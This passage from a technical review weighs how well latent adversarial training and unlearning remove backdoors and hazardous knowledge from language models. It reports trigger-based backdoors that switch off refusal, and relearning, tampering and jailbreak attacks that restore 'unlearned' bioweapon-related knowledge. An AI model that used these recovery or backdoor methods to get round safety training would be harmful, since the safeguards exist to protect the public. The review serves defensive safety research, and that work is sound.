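A defence can also change which error a trigger causes instead of removing its effect. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how this happens in classifiers when training increases the loss on the attacker's chosen class. If the model gives that class a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.07 and 0.03, one training step changes their scores in proportion to −0.10, +0.07 and +0.03. The step raises the runner-up's score the most and does not train the model to ignore the trigger.

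Their alternative trains the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. It penalises differences between the two predictions and, with a smaller weight, between the two hidden representations. They then compare the result with a model trained from scratch on clean data, the control the LAT experiments lack.

Comparison with a clean model, one that never had the backdoor, can reverse the ranking of two methods. In one test on Llama-2, the task was to classify film reviews and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. Preference-based unlearning did better on the usual measure of attack success, leaving 6.0% of the relevant reviews in the attacker's class, compared with 20.0% for the new method. But the new method's overall accuracy on triggered reviews was 79.4%, close to the clean model's 79.0%, while preference-based unlearning scored 66.9%.

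If a trigger still has an effect, the model doesn't necessarily still have a backdoor. The clean model, which had learned no backdoor, classified 96.1% of reviews correctly when the trigger was a rare word, but fewer when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, because that structure made the task harder.

Chapagain and colleagues evaluated only predictions, so their results do not establish that the representations became the same. The new method also failed badly in some cases. With the same kind of trigger, Mistral 7B classified only 46.8% of news articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the clean model. Training directly for identical representations, using an estimate of the trigger, did not reliably remove the backdoor.

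### Cutting a backdoor direction out of the weights

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edit the weights instead of fine-tuning the model. They compute the difference between average activations with and without a known trigger, then change the weights in layers 12 to 34 so that these layers can no longer write in the direction of that difference. Across six attacks, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on clean data left the rates at 69% and 65%, respectively.

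After the edit, activations for triggered and untriggered prompts in Gemma's last layers became indistinguishable in a plot of the backdoor direction against refusal directions. This is weak evidence of erasure, because one axis of the plot is the direction that the edit stops the layers from using, which makes the result almost inevitable. The trigger could still be detectable along other directions. The default edit also does not change the first 11 layers, and in Gaperon the trigger is recognized in the first fifth of the network.

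Kim and colleagues average activations over the tokens of the response, not the trigger, so the resulting direction partly represents what the model is saying, such as "You are stupid!" in one of the attacks. Removing this direction can stop the model from producing that response without affecting how it recognises the trigger. The low attack success rates after removal are therefore better evidence that the backdoor representation was disconnected than that it was erased.

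The backdoor direction also overlapped with the directions that control refusal. In a test with one backdoor in Gemma, removing only the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

This overlap suggests an explanation for targeted LAT's success on the competition models. Their triggers work by switching off refusal, and LAT trains refusal to survive perturbations meant to switch it off. LAT may therefore have made refusal too strong for the trigger signal to suppress, without erasing the backdoor or changing how the models recognise the triggers. Patching the LAT model's activations on triggered prompts into the original model would test this. If the trigger signal survives, it should still switch off refusal there.

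## Recovery tests: is unlearned knowledge deleted or hidden?

Nobody knows where a model stores the facts it learned in pretraining, so researchers use recovery tests to find out whether unlearning deleted them. They try to bring the knowledge back with new prompts, changes to the activations or brief retraining. If the knowledge returns faster than a model that never had it could learn it, unlearning only hid the knowledge.

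### The missing control

The ideal control is a model trained the same way but without the material to be unlearned. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as successful when the model produces the same outputs as one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. A later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), reviewed three families of unlearning methods and found none that met this standard.

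Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most studies report how much knowledge returned without knowing how quickly a model that never had it would learn it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider this the main weakness of relearning tests. Recovery after 50 steps, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps such a model would need.

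They also give a formal definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning removed that fact, the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after pretraining, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the true answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition concerns the weights, so a failed probe cannot establish removal. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do poorly although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

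### Harry Potter under five kinds of prompt

The mildest recovery tests change only the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, then asked it to continue Potter-related passages in five conditions: plain prompts, Spanish translations, a jailbreak about a grandmother who used to read the books aloud, a three-paragraph summary of the series, and the first ten lines of the first book.

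GPT-4 graded each continuation from 0 to 3. A continuation with a detail unique to the books counted as 1, one with only typical themes such as wizards counted as 0.2, and anything else counted as 0. The familiarity score is the average of these values. A score of 0.039 could therefore mean that about 4 continuations in 100 contained a detail unique to the books, or that about 20 in 100 contained only typical themes.

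The baseline was a contrastive version of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model toward generic text and away from the original books.

| Model | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
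| Contrastive version with LAT | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

The LAT model had the lowest score in every condition, including the plain prompts, although its advantage with the opening lines was much smaller than the measurement error. The perturbations therefore helped the model resist prompts unlike those in training. But a model that had only learned to avoid the subject of wizards in any language would score just as low, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain these models to check whether the knowledge was still there.

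### Relearning from two examples

Another relearning test covered hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B-beta was trained to unlearn biology and cybersecurity texts with gradient ascent or RMU, each with and without LAT. The results were measured with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, on which guessing scores 0.25.

The relearning attack used only two texts, drawn at random from the material the model should have forgotten, and trained the model on those same two for up to 20 steps. The table shows the best score from tests after 5, 10 and 20 steps, with standard errors over three runs.

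| Model | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.625 | 0.432 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.630 ± 0.015 | 0.422 ± 0.009 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 0.554 ± 0.038 | 0.400 ± 0.011 |
| RMU | 0.503 ± 0.058 | 0.350 ± 0.012 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.430 ± 0.074 | 0.310 ± 0.020 |

None of the four differences between a method and its LAT version reaches two standard errors, but all four favour LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the results as the share of lost performance that relearning restored:

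share = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

On average, relearning restored 74.7% of the loss without LAT and 59.9% with it.

With gradient ascent, relearning restored a smaller share of the lost biology score in the LAT model than in the model without LAT, but it added more points. Without LAT, unlearning lowered the score by 0.251 and relearning raised it by 0.256, from 0.374 to 0.630, restoring about 102% of the drop. With LAT, unlearning lowered the score by 0.356 and relearning raised it by 0.285, from 0.269 to 0.554, restoring about 80%.

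For RMU on cybersecurity, scores rose by 6.6 points both without LAT (from 0.284 to 0.350) and with it (from 0.244 to 0.310). This recovered 45% of the score lost to unlearning without LAT and 35% with it. The shares differ only because the LAT model started from a lower score.

The score after relearning shows how much an attacker could get out of the model, and by that measure LAT helped. The share recovered shows how much of the unlearning the attack undid, so it favors methods that lowered the score further before the attack. The number of points gained shows how much performance the attack recovered, but gradient ascent without LAT was already back at the original score and had little room to gain more. Scores also have a floor near 0.25, where extra suppression no longer lowers them.

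These measures cannot show that LAT deleted any of the knowledge, because LAT might only have made it slower to recover. However, the absolute gains show that much of what the test measures survived. Two texts cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered performance must have come from something already in the weights.

Part of the recovery could be a renewed ability to exploit patterns in multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the same biology benchmark. That strategy would be enough to reach the 0.430 for RMU with LAT, but not the 0.554 for gradient ascent with LAT.

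### Why RMU with LAT misdirects activations

A low score after RMU is weak evidence of deletion for a more basic reason, which follows from the loss. Let a be the activation that enters RMU's target layer and F that layer's computation. With the adversary at the layer before, the part of the loss for forbidden text is

‖F(a + δ) − k·u‖²

This is zero when F maps a, and every nearby activation the adversary can reach, to the same scaled random vector k·u. The target layer then passes on almost nothing that distinguishes one forbidden text from another. LAT enlarges the region that F maps to k·u, so a small perturbation no longer restores the original signal.

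The loss does not constrain facts stored elsewhere. Training changed MLP weights in only three layers, so anything stored in later layers stayed unchanged, but those layers no longer received the input that would normally retrieve it. Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU and similar methods as "suppression-intended", meaning they are designed to restrict the model's behaviour, even though it may still encode the knowledge. This account also fits the earlier finding that removing one direction from an RMU model's activations restored some of its biology knowledge.

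### Latent adversarial unlearning

Gradient ascent at least tries to make the forgotten answer itself unlikely. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, combined it with a latent adversary in a method they call latent adversarial unlearning. With the earlier notation, the objective is

max over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

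Here y is the answer the model should forget, and κ is the bound on the perturbation. The adversary lowers the loss on y to bring the answer back, and the weight update raises the loss under that perturbation. This reverses the usual LAT objective because the training example now contains the unwanted answer.

They built two versions. AdvGA uses this loss directly. AdvNPO uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), which replaces plain gradient ascent with

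−(2/β) log σ( −β log[P(y)/P₀(y)] )

where P₀ is again the probability under the original model. Gradient ascent keeps pushing however unlikely the answer has become, which can ruin the model. NPO eases off. With β = 1, its push falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the answer is ten times less likely than it was.

The main tests checked how well models forgot well-known people, such as Stephen King. The score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 76.9% before unlearning to 68.4% with gradient ascent, 57.2% with AdvGA, 40.3% with NPO and 15.5% with AdvNPO. However, AdvNPO also damaged more knowledge of related subjects.

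Yuan and colleagues then searched for suffixes that would make the models recall the forgotten answers. Under this attack, models trained without latent perturbations recovered nearly twice as much of the forgotten material as models trained with them. Suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well against an NPO model as suffixes optimised on the NPO model itself. This suggests that NPO left much of the original mechanism for recalling the answers intact.

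The paper's tests of its training procedure again raise doubt about how much the adversary's search helps. With no search steps and only a small random perturbation, the method still beat unlearning without perturbations. Adding search steps improved the results at first, then made them worse. At least some of the benefit therefore came from random noise rather than from the search. Perturbing early layers worked best, but perturbing the embeddings did not work.

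Yuan and colleagues measured only the models' outputs. They did not retrain the models or inspect their activations, so AdvNPO could have lowered the scores by deleting the knowledge or by suppressing it more strongly.

### Stronger attacks on a LAT-unlearned model

A broader test of RMU with LAT gives a less favourable result than the two-example attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It then tested five attacks on the input text and six that tamper with the model by perturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. Each attack that searched for a perturbation or suffix had to work across many questions, so it could not succeed by forcing one chosen answer.

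The table gives biology scores for four of the methods. The last column shows the share of lost performance, calculated with the earlier formula. TAR directly trains a model to withstand fine-tuning.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
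| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

RMU with LAT regained about as many points as RMU alone (32 against 31), but this was a larger share of the points it had lost to unlearning, and it ended with a higher score. The advantage that Sheshadri and colleagues found on Zephyr therefore did not carry over to this model. The comparison is limited because Che and colleagues used one checkpoint from one training run of each method, and the LAT version had unlearned less before any attack. The TAR model resisted much better but could barely write coherent text.

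The paper reports that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although its listed settings include attacks of 25 and 50 steps. The most revealing attack was one of the shortest: a single step on 64 harmless biology papers raised the scores of six of the eight unlearned models by more than 25 points. One step on harmless papers cannot teach a model hazardous biology, so those models must have kept most of what they appeared to lose.

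In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), training on data unrelated to biology almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU (without LAT) and with another method, LLMU.

### Scoring facts that retraining never mentioned

Retraining on the forbidden subject is a stronger attack, but it may teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts into two sets, T and V. They make the model unlearn both sets, retrain it on T, and test it only on V. The facts must be independent enough that nobody could guess those in V from those in T. One of their datasets asks for the years of twentieth-century events, where knowing one event's year is little help in guessing another's.

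In each test, T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the model could not succeed just by repeating familiar wording. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

Giving the original model the same retraining is a useful control, because practice with the question format could improve either model. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after each unlearning method tested, as long as unlearning had left other abilities mostly intact. The main methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a loss on retained text, and training on wrong answers.

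The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge was still there. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on made-up names and birth years, then used unlearning to try to remove them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust for these facts than for knowledge from pretraining. Testing LAT on invented facts could therefore make it look more effective than it is on real ones.

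None of the three main methods used LAT, but the test would suit it well. The two-example attack uses very little data so that it doesn't teach the model the answers, but this also makes the attack weak. If the facts used for retraining are independent of the facts being tested, researchers could retrain a LAT model much more extensively and still know that any recovered answer was already in its weights.

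### Neurons that suppress an answer

If the knowledge survives, something else in the network must be keeping it out of the output. *Erase or Hide?* attributes this to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to push the model away from the forgotten answer while the neurons that support it stay active. In this 2025 paper, Yang, Kim and colleagues score each neuron's influence on an answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

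where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it works against it. Suppose one neuron scores 0.4 before and after unlearning, while another goes from 0 to −0.3. The answer has become less likely, but its original support has not changed.

They compared these scores in Llama-3.2 3B before and after it unlearned facts about celebrities. With most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank, the pattern they expected if unlearning hides knowledge.

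A flaw in the measure could produce part of this pattern by itself. The slope ∂P/∂h equals P(1 − P) times the slope of the log-odds of the answer. If unlearning lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, P(1 − P) rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Every score then nearly triples, even if each neuron affects the log-odds as before. The calculation would count this as growth in negative influence and no loss of positive influence.

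The better evidence comes from an intervention by Yang and colleagues, who added a penalty that stops negative influence from growing during unlearning, so the model has to reduce the positive influence instead. They then retrained each model on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that it had got wrong after unlearning. Accuracy on those rose from zero to 48.1% for ordinary gradient ascent with a loss on retained facts, but only to 14.8% with the penalty added. For RMU, it rose to 52.6%.

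Low figures in this test do not necessarily indicate recovery. Guessing gets about a third of questions right, and the test includes only questions the model had answered wrongly, so a model that merely changed its guesses would get some right. The difference between 48.1% and 14.8% still supports the idea that suppressing neurons make unlearning easier to reverse.

Yang and colleagues did not test LAT. When the adversary restores an unlearned answer, the weight update can weaken the neurons that support it or strengthen those that suppress it. Attacking the suppressing neurons makes them less reliable, which should favour weakening the supporting ones. But the model could also add new suppressing neurons after the last perturbed layer, where the adversary can affect them only indirectly. Measuring each neuron's effect on the log-odds, in models unlearned with and without LAT, would show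 which change is larger.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) includes a control that most studies lack. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text and all seven Harry Potter books, and a control of the same size on the web text alone. They then fine-tuned each model on part of the books and tracked how well it predicted the rest. Before fine-tuning, the control had learned about Harry Potter only from the web text, which makes it the right baseline for unlearning the books.

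Fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning in an ordinary model within 10 steps. The model's loss on the unseen passages dropped sharply, while the control improved much more gradually.

Ghosal and colleagues designed a model to make unlearning easy. Each source of training text activates a set of MLP neurons shared by all sources, plus its own small selection from a pool containing most of the model's MLP neurons. Details specific to one source tend to collect in its selection. When the researchers deactivated the selection for Harry Potter, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as the control.

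This match shows a limit of even the best relearning test. The deactivated neurons still contain the books unless someone sets their weights to zero, but fine-tuning cannot use neurons that are switched off. The test therefore shows that the active part of the network has no advantage in relearning the books, but not that the stored information is gone. This distinction matters less for a model after LAT, because none of its neurons are switched off in this way.

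O'Brien and colleagues made the closest comparison of this kind for LAT. They built the filtered models that Barez and colleagues describe, which were pretrained on data filtered to exclude text on biological threats. They then applied circuit breaking, either alone or with latent adversaries at six layers, to a model trained on all the data. The filtered models are only an approximate control because the filters also removed some harmless science.

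The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT. The general text could not have supplied the missing knowledge, so that knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights. When the researchers fine-tuned directly on biology papers, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the models with the other defences.

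LAT did much better against perturbations of the activations. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking with LAT resisted these attacks better than filtering did, although filtering did better when the model had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. LAT made the defence robust to the kind of attack used in its training, but did not make the knowledge hard to restore by changing the weights. These experiments added LAT to circuit breaking, so the result may not hold for LAT combined with gradient ascent.

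When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it to answer correctly, as one would expect of models that lack certain facts but can still understand the subject. Adding circuit breaking, with or without LAT, made them much worse at this. The defence had interfered with how the models process the whole topic, including facts given in the prompt.

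## A matched comparison: are robust representations more concept-like?

Ablation, stitching and relearning measure how easily someone can remove a representation or bring it back. A representation could do well on all of them without tracking anything a person would recognise. To tell concept-like representations from resistant ones, researchers need tests that a resistant but meaningless representation would fail. Such a representation could pass several standard measures of interpretability.

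### How a meaningless representation would score

Take the earlier example of a model whose refusals depend on a strong signal for the names of toxic chemicals, not on harm.

A direction that represents harm should separate harmful from harmless requests even in wordings and languages that researchers did not use to find it. New vocabulary is a harder test than a new language. The chemical-name signal would do no better than chance on requests about fraud or knives, but it might still do well on translations, because a translated request for cyanide still mentions cyanide.

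Ordinary chat models already separate harmful from harmless requests well across languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a harmfulness direction in three chat models from requests in ten widely used languages, then applied it to 13 other languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher on this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Yet the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten common languages and only 43.9% in the six rarest, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Harmful requests scored lower in those six languages than in the common ones, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse. Good separation after LAT would therefore be weak evidence that LAT had an effect, since models show it without LAT and do not always refuse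 the harmful requests it distinguishes.

Ablation can test whether a model uses a direction. When Aziz and colleagues removed their direction at the best layer, refusals in the common languages fell almost to zero in Qwen2.5-7B and below 15% in the other two models. Removing the chemical-name signal would also reduce refusals, because that signal is what makes the model refuse. Ablation can separate harm from chemical names only if the test includes harmful requests that don't name a chemical or harmless requests that do.

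*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a 2019 paper, proposes checking a probe by training it again on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. A probe that relies on the chemical-name signal could still have high selectivity if most of the harmful requests in the test mentioned chemicals. Interventions can be selective too. Removing a representation of harm should change the answers to harmful requests and little else, whereas removing the chemical-name signal would also change answers about storing bleach.

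Sparse decomposition measures how well an SAE can rebuild activations from a few features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed activations from both about equally well. A representation that encodes nothing the model has learned can therefore get a good score.

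Another test is whether someone can describe a feature well enough to predict when it will be active. Usually a language model does this by reading texts that activate the feature, writing a description, and using that description to pick out new texts or words that activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues found that features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports only slightly higher scores for a trained model than for a random one.

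Many features in random models respond to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this by computing the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. A feature that responds only to "cyanide" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models but not of random ones. The chemical-name signal would still get a high naming score, because "names of toxic chemicals" describes it accurately. The test is informative about harm only if people have to predict the signal on harmful requests that don't share words that signal harm.

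Describing what a feature does to the output may be a stricter test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that intervening on random features had uninterpretable effects, even in late layers.

Comparing circuit sizes could even favour the meaningless representation, because looking up a list of chemical names probably takes fewer connections than judging what someone intends to do. A smaller circuit is easier to trace, but it need not involve a concept.

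### Comparing models with people

A more direct test compares a model's representations with human judgements. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, using 23 open models and 16,135 everyday actions whose morality people had judged. People consider a killing a more typical case of harm than a slap. If a model represents harm similarly, its activation for a killing should lie closer to its average activation for harm. The correlation between this closeness and human ratings averaged 0.37 at the best layer and never exceeded 0.55. In 18 of the 23 models, the average activations for care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions, although the two are opposites. Models showed similar patterns with and without safety training.

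The researchers then trained four models' internal activations to match the human judgements, without training the models' answers. They measured the match by correlating the similarity of the activations with the similarity of the human judgements across all pairs of actions. This correlation rose from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 26.2% to 14.7%. Preference training on the same judgements left the internal match almost unchanged and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 11.4 percentage points.

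Some of this gain probably came from greater caution, because the Qwen models also refused more harmless requests. A control with shuffled judgements reproduced about a fifth of the improvement on HarmBench. The rest is evidence that making representations more concept-like can make a model more robust. It does not follow that making a model more robust through LAT would make its representations more concept-like, because the chemical-name signal is robust too.

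*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse in image classifiers. It used 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers confidently choose different categories. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. On the images designed to divide it from another model, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time.

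The two classifiers always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each human choice and their average agreement with participants had to be 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in creating the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models can therefore differ from people, but all these classifiers were adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training narrowed the gap.

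### One checkpoint, with and without attacks

The closest thing to a controlled test in a language model is Elimadi's September 2026 experiment on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Elimadi continued pretraining one checkpoint on a billion tokens of web text, once normally and six times under attack. All seven runs used the same text in the same order and updated every weight. The attack was a ten-step gradient search for changes to the token embeddings that made the next token harder to predict. Across the six attacked runs, each change was limited to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, and the loss under attack made up 20% or 50% of the total loss.

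Elimadi matched the models on indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". The main comparison uses the most robust model, which was trained with the largest perturbations and the larger share of its loss computed under attack. An attack raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. The robust model chose the right name in 99.4% of prompts and the standard model in 99.6%, so any internal differences are unlikely to arise because one model can't do the task.

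Elimadi trained separate SAEs on the two models' activations at the input to block 8, with the same dictionary size and average number of active features.

| Measure | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 |
| Features active on the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features behind 90% of the estimated effect on the answer | 343 | 276 |
| Decay exponent of the activations' variance | 0.923 | 0.987 |

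The 2.65% reduction in error is small but much larger than the variation between SAEs trained with different random seeds. However, the error did not track robustness closely across the six adversarial models. Two of them with almost equal robustness had errors of 1.1242 and 1.1432 on a slightly different version of the measure, a difference about 70% as large as the one between the standard model and the main robust model.

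The number of active features fell steadily as robustness increased. The robust model may reuse a few general features across prompts, which would make its representations more concept-like, or it may distinguish fewer things. The estimated effect was about equally concentrated in both models, with 90% of it coming from 23% of the active features in the robust model and 21% in the standard one. The decrease in active features may not generalise, because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could increase the number of features in wide image networks.

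The decay exponent, called α-ReQ, does not depend on an SAE. It describes how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the strongest direction to the weakest:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th strongest direction. The 100th direction has 11.9% as much variance as the 10th with the standard model's exponent, and 10.3% with the robust model's. The exponent rose with robustness at every step of the sweep, so the change in representation is not just an artefact of the SAEs. But, as with the image classifiers, the SAE error may be lower simply because the activations vary along fewer directions, which can happen when a representation loses information.

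### How the circuits compared

To compare circuits, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections, or edges, between the model's attention heads and MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer. The procedure keeps the top k edges at their normal values and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the normal behaviour that survives:

F(k) = (circuit score − swapped score) / (normal score − swapped score)

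The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. If it is 4 normally, −4 with the names swapped and 2.8 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 6.8 of the 8-point difference, so its faithfulness is 85%. Elimadi repeated the experiment with a second collection of web text, FineWeb. The table shows the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
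|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the robust model needed a larger circuit in the main comparison and a smaller one on FineWeb, but Elimadi does not count a circuit below 85% as faithful. At 90% and above, the robust model's circuits were much smaller in both comparisons. The three other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks also needed no more than 2,000 edges at either of the two highest levels.

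These ratios exaggerate the difference between the underlying curves. With 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 87% for the standard model and 91% for the robust one. The standard model reached 89% with 2,000 edges, about a point short of the 90% level, so it counts as needing 4,000. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell back to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, reducing its advantage from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model, on 200 prompts, and did not estimate how much the results would vary with other prompts.

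Perturbation resistance could also produce smaller circuits by itself. Giving thousands of edges the wrong values perturbs the network, and a model trained under perturbation might keep its answer more easily. The standard model did better with 128 to 512 edges in the main comparison, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Perturbing randomly chosen edges in both models would test it.

### The concept that became weaker

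The second task, Greater-Than, tests a concept that people certainly recognise. The model completes a sentence about something that lasted from, for example, 1732 to 17–, and should favour endings above 32. The score is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. It was 0.706 for the original checkpoint, 0.671 for the standard model and 0.442 for the robust one. Across the sweep, more robust models generally did worse.

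The robust model also used fewer features on this task (360 against 563) and needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000). But it performed worse on the task, so Elimadi does not treat these figures as a fair comparison. A model that had partly lost the ability to tell which year is later could look simpler for that reason alone. In Elimadi's earlier toy networks, adversarial training dropped weak features, and the same may have happened here to a feature people would want to keep. Similar losses might go unnoticed on the name task, because accuracy measures only whether the right name scores higher, not by how much.

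The experiment did not test whether the robust model's features are more meaningful to people, and the paper reports no ratings of the features' meaning by humans or by a language model. One appendix reports a test of selectivity, which switched off the 100 most influential features one at a time and measured how much the model's whole output changed. On the name task, the robust model's features had smaller side effects with two SAE seeds and larger ones with the third, so there was no reliable difference.

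The results also transfer poorly to LAT. Elimadi's adversary perturbs embeddings rather than hidden layers, and the training is a long run of continued pretraining rather than a short safety fine-tune. GPT-2 Small has no refusal behaviour to study. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a small language model's representations more compressible, and it can probably make the model's high-faithfulness circuits smaller.

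### How far to trust a sparse autoencoder

Even the compressibility result depends partly on whether SAEs measure what researchers hope they do. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by changing one word in a short text and comparing the most active features before and after. When they replaced the word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of those features stayed the same. When they instead searched for the replacement that would reduce this overlap the most, it fell to roughly 20–30%.

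If SAE features were stable concepts, a synonym should have changed few of them. But the model's own representation might have changed too, so the researchers trained linear probes on its activations to detect the text's general category, such as whether it was harmful or about business. After the adversarial changes, the probes missed the category at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the SAE, although a probe for such a broad category could miss finer changes in the activations. Synonym swaps also never turned on or off any of the individual features the researchers had selected, so strong features may be more reliable than the full list.

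An SAE can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. One of the three was BatchTopK, the type Elimadi used.

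Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models to compare fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour with their features, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A 2.65% improvement in reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence about whether features are meaningful.

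The synonym test could still be useful for comparing a LAT model with its original. More stable features would be an encouraging sign, provided they still responded to changes in meaning. Replacing "poison" with "feed" in a request about a neighbour's dog should change the active features much more than replacing "dog" with "hound". A model that had merely become insensitive to single words would show little change in either case.

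### The missing experiment

A literature search found the following tests on models after each kind of training.

| Test | LAT | ReFAT | Embedding-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
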